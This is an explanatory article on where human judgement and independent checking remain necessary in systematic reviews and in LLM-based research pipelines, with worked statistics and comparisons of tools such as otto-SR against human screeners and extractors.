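# Human judgement in automated evidence synthesis

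## How evidence is synthesised and where people decide

Evidence synthesis combines findings from many sources into one answer to a question. Its most formal version is the systematic review, which follows a preset protocol for finding, selecting and appraising studies. Medicine relies on systematic reviews because single trials are often small and often disagree, while writers of treatment guidelines need one answer. Teams of researchers used to do nearly all of this work by hand, over many months.

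Software built on language models now does parts of evidence synthesis, and sometimes all of it. An automated research pipeline is a series of software steps, most of them run by language models, that turns a question into a cited report. Several companies sell such pipelines as research tools, often under the name "deep research". Answer engines, which are search products and chatbots that return a written answer with links, do a quicker version of the same job.

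Developers and review teams often reassure people that there is still a "human in the loop". Frederickson, in *Distinguishing Verification from Judgment in Human-in-the-Loop Evidence Synthesis* (2026), an abstract for the November conference of the health-economics society ISPOR, objects that the phrase covers two different activities. In verification, a person checks an output against a target that is already fixed, such as a number printed in a paper. In judgement, a person chooses the target, or chooses which kind of error to accept, because no fixed target settles what a good answer would be. A second reviewer helps with verification, but Frederickson argues that adding one to a judgement resolves nothing until somebody states the decision rule and the trade-off behind it. The abstract is a conceptual analysis without data, so it cannot show how often reviewers do each, but the distinction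 is useful for following a question through a review.

### One question through a systematic review

Suppose a team wants to review whether a given drug lowers blood pressure. *Searching for studies* (2022), training slides from Cochrane, the international organisation that publishes many of the best-known reviews in health care, lists ten steps, three of which come before anyone looks for a study: define the question, plan the eligibility criteria, and plan the methods. The team has to decide which patients it cares about, at what dose, compared with what, and for how long. It also has to decide whether blood pressure is the outcome that matters or only a stand-in for strokes and deaths. In *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*, a chapter of Cochrane's handbook, Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024) ask review authors to sort outcomes into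 critical, important and unimportant for the decision at hand, and to put no more than seven in the main table. These choices all require judgement, but once the protocol exists, many later decisions become verification, because anyone can apply a rule such as "adults with a reading above 140".

The search comes next. *A practical guide to evaluating sensitivity of literature search strings* describes search design as a balance between retrieving most of the relevant records and limiting the number of irrelevant ones. Broader terms retrieve more of both. A searcher can check that a search retrieves the trials the team already knows about, but deciding how many irrelevant records are worth reading to find one more trial takes judgement.

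Screening means deciding which of the studies found meet the inclusion criteria. Cochrane's *Selecting studies to include in the review (C39-C42)* requires at least two people to decide independently whether each study qualifies, with a procedure for resolving disagreements set beforehand. The stated reasons are that a person working alone makes mistakes and that their biases can shape the selection. A second screener is desirable but not mandatory for the first pass over titles and abstracts.

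Sensitivity and specificity measure how well a person or a model screens records. Sensitivity is the share of relevant records kept, and specificity is the share of irrelevant records rejected. Suppose a search returns 1,000 records, of which 20 are relevant. A screener who keeps 18 of the 20 and rejects 931 of the 980 irrelevant records has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. Neither measure is enough alone. A screener who rejected everything would be right about 98% of the records but have a sensitivity of zero. A more generous screener might keep all 20 relevant records but reject only 784 of the others, a specificity of 80%. The team would then have to read 147 more irrelevant papers in full to gain two relevant trials. A team preparing a quick briefing might decide against this, but a team looking for a rare harm should probably accept it. Frederickson includes this sort of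 borderline screening among examples of judgement, since the right balance depends on the purpose of the review.

Much of data extraction, the copying of needed facts and figures out of each included study, is pure verification. If a trial reports a standard error of 1.5 mmHg in a group of 100 patients and the review needs the standard deviation, anyone can check that it is 1.5 × √100 = 15 mmHg. Cochrane requires two people to extract outcome data independently. But reviewers must also choose which figures to use, because one trial may report blood pressure sitting and standing, at six weeks and at twelve, as a final value and as a change from the start. Li, Higgins and Deeks (2024), in *Collecting data*, another chapter of the handbook, warn that results can vary greatly with this choice, and they advise teams to write an order of preference into the protocol.

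The same problem recurs across trials, where Frederickson calls it outcome harmonisation. Suppose some trials took readings in a clinic and others used a monitor worn for 24 hours. Including both kinds of reading makes the review more complete, but including only one makes the figures easier to compare. Two extractors who copy every number correctly can still disagree about which readings to include.

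The team then rates each trial's risk of bias, the chance that flaws in its design, conduct or reporting distort its result. Cochrane's tool for randomised trials covers five areas: how the trial allocated patients to groups, departures from the planned treatment, missing data, how the investigators measured the outcome, and whether they picked which result to report. A reader can check some of this in the paper, for example that 12% of the drug group dropped out but only 5% of the placebo group. But the paper usually doesn't report whether the people who left were the ones whose blood pressure had stayed high, and the reviewer has to decide how much that matters.

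Pooling merges the trials' results into one estimate. The arithmetic is mechanical, but people must first make two judgements. The first is whether the trials are similar enough to combine. In Frederickson's example of population similarity, a trial in otherwise healthy fifty-year-olds and a trial in people with kidney disease may be similar enough for one comparison but not for another. The second is which statistical model to use. A fixed-effect model assumes that all the trials estimate the same true effect, and weights each result by 1/SE², where SE is its standard error. A random-effects model assumes that the true effect varies between trials, and weights each result by 1/(SE² + τ²), where τ² is the variance between trials.

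Suppose one trial finds a fall of 10 mmHg (SE 1) and another finds a fall of 4 mmHg (SE 2). The fixed-effect estimate is (10 × 1 + 4 × 0.25) / 1.25 = 8.8 mmHg, with a 95% confidence interval from 7.0 to 10.6. One standard formula puts τ² at 15.5 for these trials, which gives a random-effects estimate of about 7.3, with an interval from 1.4 to 13.1. The choice of model alone makes the interval more than three times as wide. Schünemann and colleagues let review authors choose the model they consider appropriate.

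Last comes the certainty of the whole body of evidence. Cochrane and more than 100 other organisations use a system called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which has four levels: high, moderate, low and very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from non-randomised studies usually starts at low. Reviewers then look for five reasons to downgrade:

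- risk of bias in the studies;
- inconsistency, meaning results that differ without explanation;
- indirectness, meaning evidence about somewhat different patients, treatments or outcomes;
- imprecision, as when the confidence interval is too wide to act on;
- publication bias, meaning that studies with unwelcome results may never have appeared.

Reviewers usually downgrade the evidence by one level for a serious problem and by two for a very serious one. In one of the chapter's examples, the evidence on surgery for a slipped disc is downgraded two levels for risk of bias because it comes from a single trial in which the surgeon knew who had been operated on and rated the results crudely.

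For the blood pressure drug, indirectness depends on the question set in the protocol. If the question was only about blood pressure, trials that measured blood pressure give direct evidence. If a guideline panel wants to prevent strokes, the same trials give indirect evidence, and their certainty rating may drop a level. Carrying a risk-of-bias rating into GRADE also requires a decision, because "some concerns" can count as no limitation or as a serious one. Schünemann and colleagues call the final level "a result of judgement", and they require authors to justify and document it.

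### The same question through a research pipeline

Now suppose someone types the question into a research tool. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes in unusual detail how one such tool worked in June 2025. The tool used Anthropic's Claude models of the time, which are now well out of date, but the division of labour is easy to follow. OpenAI's *Deep Research Agents Cookbook* describes similar pipelines, with a step that enriches the user's question.

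A lead agent, which is a language model that can plan and use tools in a loop, reads the question, plans a strategy and saves it to memory. It then creates subagents that work in parallel, giving each an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and task limits. For the blood pressure question, one might look for trials, another for regulators' documents and a third for side effects. Each subagent starts with short, broad web searches, evaluates the results, narrows its queries and returns condensed findings. The lead agent synthesises these findings and either sends out more subagents or stops. Finally, a separate citation agent checks the documents and the report to find where citations belong.

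| What a review team decides | Kind of decision | What settles it in the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Which patients, comparisons and outcomes count | Judgement | The lead agent's choice, from the user's wording |
| How widely to search, and when to stop | Judgement | Effort rules in a prompt, then the lead agent's choice |
| Which studies to read and include | Verification, with judgement at the border | The search engine's ranking, then a subagent's choice |
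| Which figure to take from a study | Verification if the protocol has a rule, otherwise judgement | A subagent's choice |
| How far to trust a study | Mostly judgement | General advice in a prompt, applied by a subagent |
| How to combine the results, and how certain to sound | Judgement | The lead agent's choice |
| Which source supports which statement | Mostly verification | The citation agent |

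Human judgement enters through the prompts. Anthropic's engineers studied how skilled people do research and wrote their strategies down for the agents, including careful evaluation of sources. But they had to write one set of instructions for all questions, before seeing any of the sources. Under the prompts' effort rules, a simple factual question gets one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls, while complex research may get more than ten subagents. "Does this drug lower blood pressure?" could be classed as either, so the lead agent's classification determines whether the user gets something like a quick look-up or something closer to a review.

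Cochrane requires two people to assess the same study separately, so that one person's mistakes or biases are less likely to decide the matter. Anthropic, by contrast, treats duplicated work as a fault to remove. When its lead agent gave vague instructions about a semiconductor shortage, two subagents investigated the same supply chains, and the engineers responded with more detailed task descriptions. Avoiding duplication makes sense for coverage and speed. On Anthropic's internal evaluation, a lead agent with subagents outperformed a single agent by 90.2%. The company's example is finding all the board members of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500 share index. That task has a fixed answer, so the result is weaker evidence of how well the system handles questions without one.

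The order of work differs too. Li and colleagues tell reviewers to record where in a report each piece of information came from, and to copy the passage behind any judgement, before the analysis begins. Anthropic's citation agent starts from existing findings and an existing report, so it can find passages that support a sentence only after the evidence has been selected and weighed.

### What it takes to judge a source

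The table's row on trusting a study leaves out the most detail. Much of the information people use to judge a source is not in the source itself. It includes what the author, journal or website has published before, how well that work held up, and who has an interest in the outcome. Li and colleagues have reviewers collect information on each study's funding and its authors' financial ties. Reviewers can verify who paid for a trial, but they must use judgement to decide how far to discount a well-run trial because the manufacturer paid for it.

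Reviewers can easily overlook whether reports are independent, and mistakes about this measurably distort the results. Several papers can report one trial, sometimes with no authors in common, no reference to each other and conflicting details, and Li and colleagues say that linking them may take "detective work". Suppose a team counts the larger fall in the example above twice because two papers describe the same trial. The fixed-effect estimate rises from 8.8 to 9.3 mmHg, and its standard error shrinks from 0.89 to 0.67, so the estimate looks more precise than it is. Similarly, ten web articles that all repeat one press release make a claim look better supported than it is.

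How strong a source is depends partly on how well it fits the question. Schünemann and colleagues give the example of heart-disease trials in which most patients also had diabetes. These trials are good evidence about heart patients with diabetes, but only indirect evidence about heart patients in general. A manufacturer's web page is a reasonable source for which doses the company sells, but a poor one for whether they work.

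People can look up dates and retractions, but these checks can miss problems. An old trial may have compared the drug with a treatment that nobody now uses, and an entry in a trial register may be out of date if the investigators changed their methods during the trial. Cochrane requires reviewers to examine retraction notices and published corrections, because some studies turn out to be fraudulent or fatally flawed. A copy of a retracted paper on another website may not be marked as retracted.

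### Three places where people can leave

People make decisions at three points in automated evidence synthesis. The most obvious is during the review, when a person screens studies, extracts data and rates the evidence. People also work on the pipeline before its release, testing it on sample questions and reading the output. Anthropic reports, for example, that its testers noticed a bias in the choice of sources. A model grader, which is a language model that scores another model's output, can do some of that testing. The third point is at the end, when a reader opens a citation, a peer reviewer or editor examines the manuscript, or a guideline panel approves the conclusion.

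These people see different things, so one cannot simply replace another. A screener sees the studies that the review leaves out. A tester sees many reports, but not the one a particular user will rely on. A reader sees only the finished report, and nothing in its text shows that a trial is missing. To address this, Cochrane requires authors to document their selection and list the excluded studies that a user might have expected to find, with at least one reason for each. Anthropic's account describes no such list. The user receives the report and the citations for what went into it.

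## Why an independent human check finds errors

Cochrane's rule is that two people screen separately, because the second can catch eligible studies that the first misses. Suppose each screener misses 10% of the eligible studies and their errors are independent, so the second is no more likely to miss a study that the first missed than any other. If the team keeps every record that either screener selects, it loses only the studies that both miss, which are 1% of the eligible studies (0.10 × 0.10).

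Now suppose that the second screener can see the first one's decisions and accepts 80% of them without reading the record. She misses a study that the first screener missed if she accepts the decision unread, or if she reads the record and makes her own mistake. The joint miss rate is 0.10 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 8.2%, barely better than the 10% for one screener alone. *Enhancing the quality of systematic reviews and meta-analyses* therefore recommends that screeners work "blind to each other's ratings".

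The rule for combining the two opinions also affects how many eligible studies are lost. *Use of cost-effectiveness analysis to compare the efficiency of study identification methods* compares a "safety first" approach, where one reviewer's vote sends a record to full-text reading, with a stricter one where both reviewers must agree after discussion. If a team required both votes without discussion, the two independent screeners above would lose 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19% of the eligible studies, nearly twice as many as either would lose alone.

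Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, a philosophical paper on how laypeople can choose between rival specialists, gives the general form of the independence argument. Let H be a claim, and let X and Y stand for two people each believing it. Learning that both believe it should multiply the odds of H by

[P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X, H) / P(Y | X, not H)].

The first bracket is the evidence from X alone, and the second is the evidence Y adds. If Y is just as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right, the second bracket equals 1, so Y adds no evidence. This holds even if Y agrees with X only 40% of the time. Goldman calls someone like Y a "non-discriminating reflector".

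Suppose two screeners, each with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, both exclude a record. If they work independently, the second exclusion multiplies the odds that the record is irrelevant by 0.95 / 0.10 = 9.5. If the second screener accepts 80% of the first's decisions unread and judges the rest independently, the multiplier is only 0.99 / 0.82 = 1.2.

Goldman allows a second person to know what the first person thinks. The second may hear the first's reasons, look for objections that the first never considered, and agree only after answering them. So a person who sees a model's output can still add evidence, provided she would have noticed if it was wrong. Blinding the second screener is an easier way to get some independence, because it doesn't rely on her being critical.

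### Two models in place of two people

Blinding stops two models from copying each other, but they may still fail on the same records because their developers trained them on similar data in similar ways. If each model has error rate p and their errors have correlation ρ, both are wrong with probability p × (ρ + (1 − ρ) × p). This is the screening formula with ρ in place of the 80% of decisions accepted unread.

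In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured ρ for three recent models from different companies: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each model picked the better of two responses in 400 pairs with a trusted answer. The models were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. If the same correlation held in screening, two models that each missed 10% of eligible studies would both miss 0.10 × (0.56 + 0.44 × 0.1) = 6.0% of them. Choosing between two responses is a different task from screening abstracts, so the figure for screening could be lower or higher.

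Running one model twice helps even less. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) estimated a median correlation of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84 between repeated runs of the same model.

Adding more models doesn't remove the problem either. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), 15 leading models were all wrong on 3.3% of the questions, while a standard statistical model based on their pairwise correlations predicted 0.11%, so some questions seem to be hard for all of them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. A screening team could recover some of what a majority vote misses by keeping every record that at least one model selects, but it would have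 to read many more irrelevant papers.

Pairing models that fail differently would help, but the most accurate models may be the most alike. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models, now outdated, and found that the more accurate ones shared more of their errors, even across companies and designs. Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open-weight ones. But the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time, and a mixed panel of 11 models was slightly less accurate (91.5%) than the three leading models voting alone (93.3%).

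People's errors may be more independent of one another than models' errors are. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine older models whether one sentence follows from another, a task close to checking whether a source supports a statement. The nine models carried about as much information as 2.2 to 2.5 independent judges, while human annotators scored between 4.0 and 5.8 on the same measure. When all nine models agreed on the main dataset, they were right 90.9% of the time, far below the 99.99% expected from independent judges with the same accuracy. But the comparison favours people, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the correct answer, so a mistake made by most of them would count as correct.

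People also make the same mistakes as each other. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026) reports that both human screeners missed a study mainly about the review's subject, which both models found. This suggests that the best reason to pair a person with a model is that they make errors on different records, which can be true even if the person is no better than the model. *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026), a review of software for analysing student feedback, used two models as blinded screeners, warned readers not to treat them as statistically independent, and passed uncertain records to people.

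### When a check is worth its cost

Even a good check takes time. Let p be the chance that an answer is wrong, d the chance that a check detects the error, L the loss if the reader relies on the wrong answer, and c the cost of checking. Checking pays when p × d × L is greater than c. Suppose that d = 0.8, L = 100 and c = 2:

| Error rate | Expected benefit of a check | Does the reader check? | Loss from uncaught errors, per answer | Loss plus cost of checking |
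|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.0 | Yes | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 3% | 2.4 | Yes | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| 2% | 1.6 | No | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 0.8 | No | 1.0 | 1.0 |

When the error rate falls from 10% to 1%, errors fall tenfold but the harm from uncaught errors only halves, because the reader has sensibly stopped checking. As the rate falls from 3% to 2%, the harm more than triples. The reader is still better off, since she saves the effort of checking. But if the reader is a doctor and the errors harm a patient, the patient was better off with the tool that had a 3% error rate.

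The rule assumes that readers know p and L, which they usually have to guess. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue that people have mental mechanisms that guard against misinformation at a low level most of the time, and that vigilance rises when something seems wrong or the matter is important. In experiments where it mattered whether a statement was false, people did not automatically accept what they were told. Earlier experiments had seemed to show automatic belief, but they used invented meanings of Hopi words, which didn't matter to the participants. So a reader who has a lot to lose may be more alert, but she still needs some sign that an answer is doubtful.

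One reader's check can also benefit others. At an error rate of 1%, a check is worth 0.8 to the reader, but she gives up 2 to make it. If four colleagues rely on the same answer and she would tell them about any error, the check is worth 4.0 to the group, but her own benefit is still too small to justify it. Sperber (2013), in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, argues that speakers are reliable largely because their listeners are on guard. If the same holds for companies that sell research tools, every customer gains in the longer term from the few who check and complain, and individuals left to themselves will check too little.

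### What a layperson is able to detect

The value of d varies widely with the kind of error. It may be 0.8 for a wrong number in a cited paper but 0.02 for a missing trial, which leaves no trace in the report. At an error rate of 10%, a check for missing trials is then worth 0.10 × 0.02 × 100 = 0.2, a tenth of its cost.

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use to choose between experts: their arguments, whether other experts agree, third-party assessments (including credentials), their interests, and their track record. Most of these are weaker when the "expert" is an automated report. Laypeople often can't assess the technical premises of an argument, so they judge how well the speaker argues instead, and Goldman warns that polish is a poor sign of expertise. A language model can write just as smoothly when it is wrong. Agreement between two research tools is weak evidence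 that they are right if their models share errors or the tools found the same web pages.

Interests are easier to look up, and they can matter a lot. Goldman cites a comparison of published cancer drug studies in which 38% of those sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. But a reader can discount the company-sponsored studies only if the report includes their funding sources or she checks the studies herself.

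Goldman thinks that track records may be a layperson's best evidence. Laypeople can later check some claims that only specialists can assess today, such as the prediction of an eclipse. A reader can likewise test a research tool on questions whose answers have since become clear. But developers replace the models inside these tools every few months, so one version's record may be weak evidence about the next.

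### Attention and skill

A check that works on the first day may not work after six months. Bainbridge (1983), writing about industrial plants and aircraft in *Ironies of Automation*, points out that designers install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to make sure that it is working. She cites experiments in which, after about half an hour, even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a source where very little happens. Having operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

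Checking a good screening model is a similar job. If 20 of 1,000 records were relevant, a model with the sensitivity and specificity used above would wrongly exclude two records and correctly exclude 931. A person checking these exclusions would have to stay alert through 933 records to find the two errors.

Skills also fade without use. Bainbridge notes that the knowledge needed to handle unusual faults develops only through use and feedback, and she reports a worry that automated plants were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Most people who now check automated reviews presumably learned by doing reviews by hand. Successors who never do so may not recognise a suspicious trial. Bainbridge's remedies include letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, and making the computer decide by methods that people can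 follow. Similarly, a review team could screen some records without the model and have the model give a reason for each exclusion.

The analogy with plant operators is limited because they must react in real time, while a reviewer can stop, reread the paper and ask a colleague. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on automation complacency, which is poor monitoring of a system that people assume is working. They found that it occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. A team can reduce that competition by setting aside time for checking, although this raises c.

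### The case against human checks

There are good reasons to doubt the assumption made so far, that a check is worth having if it is independent and funded. *Single screening versus conventional double screening for study selection in systematic reviews* (Waffenschmidt, Knelangen and colleagues, 2019) describes double screening as resource-intensive, which is a problem for teams with deadlines and limited budgets. According to *Performing rapid reviews*, up to 40% of rapid reviews use a single researcher at each stage. A second check also takes time that could be spent on a wider search or another review.

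Human checks are also inconsistent, with single screeners missing from 0 to 58% of studies, so the value of adding a person depends heavily on who that person is. People have biases too, and Goldman observes that a bias shared by a whole discipline is especially hard for outsiders to detect, because other experts they ask are likely to share it. Two reviewers from one research group may agree only because they share a bias.

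The most serious objection is that a person with the final say can make a good system worse. Suppose a reviewer corrects half of a model's errors but also wrongly overrules 3% of its correct decisions. This reviewer would reduce a 10% error rate to 7.7% (0.05 + 0.90 × 0.03) but raise a 2% error rate to 3.9% (0.01 + 0.98 × 0.03). Bainbridge raises the underlying problem that if the computer makes a decision because human judgement is inadequate, it's unclear whose decision should stand when the two differ. She also cites a study where performance was worse with the computer's help, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload.

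This objection is weaker for screening, where a team can let the reviewer restore records but never remove them. Her mistakes then add reading time but do not exclude any studies. A similar one-way rule would not make risk-of-bias ratings safe, because wrongly rating a trial as flawed can distort a review as much as missing a real flaw.

### What would settle it

To decide whether a check is worth keeping, a team would need to measure the share of the model's errors that a person corrects and the share of its correct decisions that she wrongly changes. It should measure both while people work at their normal pace, with the model's output visible and their other duties still to do. A person's accuracy when working alone is a poor substitute, because it doesn't show whether she fails on the same records as the model. The team should repeat the test after some months, because attention and skill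 may have declined. Planting extra errors for people to find would make the test quicker, but Bainbridge warns that operators stop trusting a system whose failure rate has been raised artificially.

The reference standard can easily bias such a test. *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews using prioritization tools* used the combined results of three human screeners as its standard. Under such a standard, an eligible study that all three people missed counts as ineligible, so a model that found it would get a lower score. To count the errors that people share, a team needs to find eligible studies another way, for example by following the references in papers it has already included.

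The harm an error does is harder to estimate than its frequency. The same paper cites two earlier studies of whether single screening changes a review's conclusions. One found no change, while the other found substantial changes in three of six cases. A missed trial may matter much more in a review of three trials than in a review of forty.

A team can't measure an error rate for judgements until it has stated the decision rule that Frederickson asks for. Until then, a disagreement between two reviewers can still be useful if it makes the team notice that its protocol has no such rule.

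## Screening studies and extracting data: people, models and both together

The developers of otto-SR make the boldest claims for automated screening and extraction. Christian Cao, a medical student at the University of Toronto, built the pipeline with colleagues at Harvard, MIT and elsewhere. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (2025) reports their tests of it. A user uploads the citations from a search. According to the project's web page, *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash then converts the papers into structured text, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 screens them, and OpenAI's o3-mini-high extracts the data.

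### otto-SR against people

| Test | otto-SR | People | What counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening 32,357 citations from 5 reviews | Sensitivity 96.7%, specificity 97.9% | Sensitivity 81.7%, specificity 98.1% | The original authors' decisions after reading full texts |
| Extracting 4,495 data points from 495 studies in 7 reviews | 93.1% accuracy | 79.7% accuracy | The original extractions, after blinded adjudication |
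| Redoing 12 Cochrane reviews, with 146,276 citations | 114 eligible studies | 64 eligible studies | Two people's review of every discrepancy |

The people in the first two tests were graduate-level researchers, and those in the third were the original Cochrane authors. In screening, the graduate researchers missed 18.3% of the eligible studies, while otto-SR missed 3.3%. Otto-SR's specificity was 0.2 points lower, which across 32,357 citations comes to only about 65 more irrelevant records to read.

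The human sensitivity is surprisingly low. Cao (2026), in a conference abstract of the same title, says that otto-SR outperformed "traditional dual human workflows", and two people who screen separately should miss far fewer studies than one. Perhaps both people misjudged the same records, or perhaps the eligibility criteria were ambiguous. The original authors' decisions counted as correct, so a researcher who read an unclear criterion differently would have been marked wrong even if her reading was reasonable.

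The human extraction score also looks weak compared with other estimates. *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model* (Gartlehner, 2025), a set of slides for Cochrane, lists error rates from earlier studies: 34–36% when one reviewer works alone, 16–24% when a second reviewer checks the first one's work, and 14–16% when two reviewers extract independently. The graduate researchers' error rate of 20.3% is higher than the range for independent double extraction, which Cochrane requires for outcome data. The comparison is rough because studies count errors differently, but otto-SR's 6.9% is lower than any of these figures.

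People did much more in the third test than the totals suggest. otto-SR wrongly excluded a median of zero studies per review and found nearly twice as many eligible ones as the Cochrane authors. In the new meta-analyses, the results of two reviews became statistically significant and those of one lost significance. But two people reviewed every discrepancy, and pairs of reviewers also verified the screening and extraction outputs behind the meta-analyses. The three changed results therefore came from otto-SR and human reviewers together, and don't show what otto-SR would have produced without those checks.

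The checking was probably necessary. If otto-SR had matched its 97.9% specificity from the first test across 146,276 citations, it would have kept about 3,000 ineligible records along with the 114 eligible studies.

Some of the extra studies may also be newer than the original searches, because the developers both reproduced and updated the reviews. The 50 extra studies average about four per review, but the web page gives a median of two that the original authors "likely missed", so a few reviews probably account for much of the gain. If the Cochrane authors overlooked even half of the extra studies, published decisions like theirs are a poorer reference standard than was assumed in the first test, and otto-SR's score there may have been too low as a result.

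The developers say that redoing the 12 reviews took two days and replaced about 12 work-years. *Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews* gives earlier estimates that each reviewer needs 0.9 minutes to screen an abstract, 7 minutes to screen a full text and 53 minutes to extract a study's data. At that speed, two people who each screened 146,276 abstracts would spend about 4,400 hours in total, which is more than two years' work for one person. So the time saved is large even if the two days exclude the time people spent checking.

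No journal seems to have published the work, which remains a preprint (a paper posted before peer review). Cao also presented it at the ISPOR conference in May 2026. The first version of the preprint's abstract claimed that language models could "autonomously" conduct reviews with "superhuman performance". The revised version drops both terms, but Cao's conference abstract keeps "superhuman". Outsiders have had little chance to test the claim. UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, a page for health librarians, notes that the developers had not released the tool publicly as of 2026.

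Nature reported on the preprint in June 2025 and quoted Justin Clark, a specialist in review methods at Bond University in Australia. He objected that otto-SR "only does two of the big tasks of a review" (Price, 2025, *AI Slashes Time to Produce Gold-Standard Medical Reviews*). It did not design the review, search for studies, rate their risk of bias, analyse the data or write up the results. Clark thought software would probably be able to add studies to existing reviews automatically within a couple of years, but that a system able to produce a review from scratch would take longer. The developers have since added risk-of-bias ratings, which they report agree closely with adjudicated ratings, but people still supply the question and the citations.

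### Why other tests found worse results

In *Generative artificial intelligence use in evidence synthesis*, Clark, Barton and colleagues (2025) reviewed 19 comparisons of models with people, all published by January 2025. When models designed searches, they missed a median of 91% of the relevant studies. When they screened, they wrongly excluded a median of 28%, with results ranging from 1% to 83%. The median error rate in data extraction was 14%.

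Most of these comparisons used versions of ChatGPT no newer than GPT-4o, and a few used Claude 2, Bing AI or Perplexity, so the figures are weak evidence about current models. Clark and colleagues also found weaknesses in the studies that testing newer models would not fix. Many studies used only one review, or a few chosen for convenience. The researchers often knew the right answers before they ran the model, or adjusted the prompts until the scores improved, and both would tend to inflate the models' scores.

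Sollini, Pini and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from otto-SR's developers in *Human researchers are superior to large language models*, which appeared online in November 2025. They asked six chatbots to redo the team's own systematic review of a radioactive treatment for prostate cancer. The chatbots were given one simple prompt and a fixed set of follow-up requests, and had to find the studies themselves. Of the 18 studies in the original review, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro found 13, OpenAI's o4-mini-high found 9, xAI's Grok 3 found 8, and the others found 3 or fewer. Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not attempt the task because it had no access to a literature database.

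A score of 13 out of 18 is a sensitivity of 72%, well below otto-SR's 96.7%, but the two figures come from different tasks. otto-SR screened citations that people had already collected, whereas a chatbot in Sollini and colleagues' test could miss a study because it never found it. Clark and colleagues' medians also suggest that models find searching much harder than screening. The prompts also differed. Sollini and colleagues wanted to know how a research team with no training in prompts would fare, and they accept that better prompts might have raised the scores.

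Their paper's title claims more than the study design can support. The researchers used their own review as the reference standard, so the human score was 100% by definition. They acknowledge possible self-assessment bias and included evaluators who had not worked on the review. This could make the chatbot ratings fairer, but couldn't reveal mistakes in the review itself.

In the same paper, Grok searched the web during the extraction task, found the published review and presented the review's results table, so the researchers could not score Grok. This can happen in any test based on a published review if the model can search the web or was trained on the review, and it is easy to overlook when the model doesn't show where it found the answer.

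Scores also change quickly. In February 2025, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking found none of the 18 studies and invented 30 papers. Two months later, Gemini 2.5 Pro found 13 and invented none. But scores did not always improve. Claude Sonnet 3.7 filled in 92.4% of the extraction table correctly in February and only 81.8% in April, under the same model name.

### High sensitivity at a price

A developer can make almost any screening model sensitive by telling it to keep doubtful records. *Will generative AI help solve systematic literature reviews?* (2026), a preprint on a two-year blinded evaluation, shows how many irrelevant records this can let through. The researchers compared models with finished human reviews, using GPT-4 and several smaller models to screen 20,594 titles and abstracts, and GPT-4 Turbo to screen 2,066 full texts. When screening titles and abstracts, the models kept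 89–98% of the studies that the finished reviews went on to use, and rejected 68–89% of the irrelevant records.

For full texts, the researchers set the system up to miss as few eligible papers as possible. Its sensitivity was at least 99%, but its specificity was only 6–22%, so it would have passed 78 to 94 of every 100 ineligible papers on to a person. Its overall accuracy was high (75–93%) only because most papers at that stage were eligible, and a system that accepted every paper would have scored almost as well.

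*Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews* (2026) found a similar trade-off between models in five reviews. In title and abstract screening, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 cut the reading by 76–99% but kept only 77–89% of the eligible studies. Meta's Llama 3.1 cut the reading by 62–97% and kept 90–100% of the eligible studies. One of the reviews had only 20 eligible studies, so keeping 90% would mean losing two.

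### What models omit from the data

Models leave data out more often than they copy it wrongly. In the two-year evaluation, OpenAI's o3-mini extracted data from trials and other clinical studies, and the researchers checked 51,352 data points. Median accuracy was 100%, but median completeness was 92%. If omissions count as errors, the result is close to otto-SR's 93.1%. *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* (2025) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 3 and GPT-4o-mini on randomised trials and also found that most of what the models extracted was right, but that they missed much of what they should have found (high precision but poor recall). Prompts customised for the task raised recall by up to 15%.

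Omissions can bias a review as well as make it less complete. The two-year evaluation found lower completeness for studies with several subgroups, dense data or non-significant findings. If a model tends to skip results that show no clear effect, the pooled estimate will make treatments look better than they are, much as publication bias does. A person who only compares filled cells with the paper won't notice the omissions, so she also has to look through the paper for results that the model did not record.

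An average over all data points can also hide a serious weakness in extracting outcomes, the figures that go into a meta-analysis. *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* (2026) separated outcomes from background facts, such as patients' characteristics, in 36 studies. GPT-4o extracted 81.6% of the background items without error, but only 64.4% of the outcome items. Claude 3 Sonnet extracted 92.4% of the background items without error, and Gemini 1.5 Pro 90.2%. Asking the models to reason step by step or to review their own answers changed these scores only modestly.

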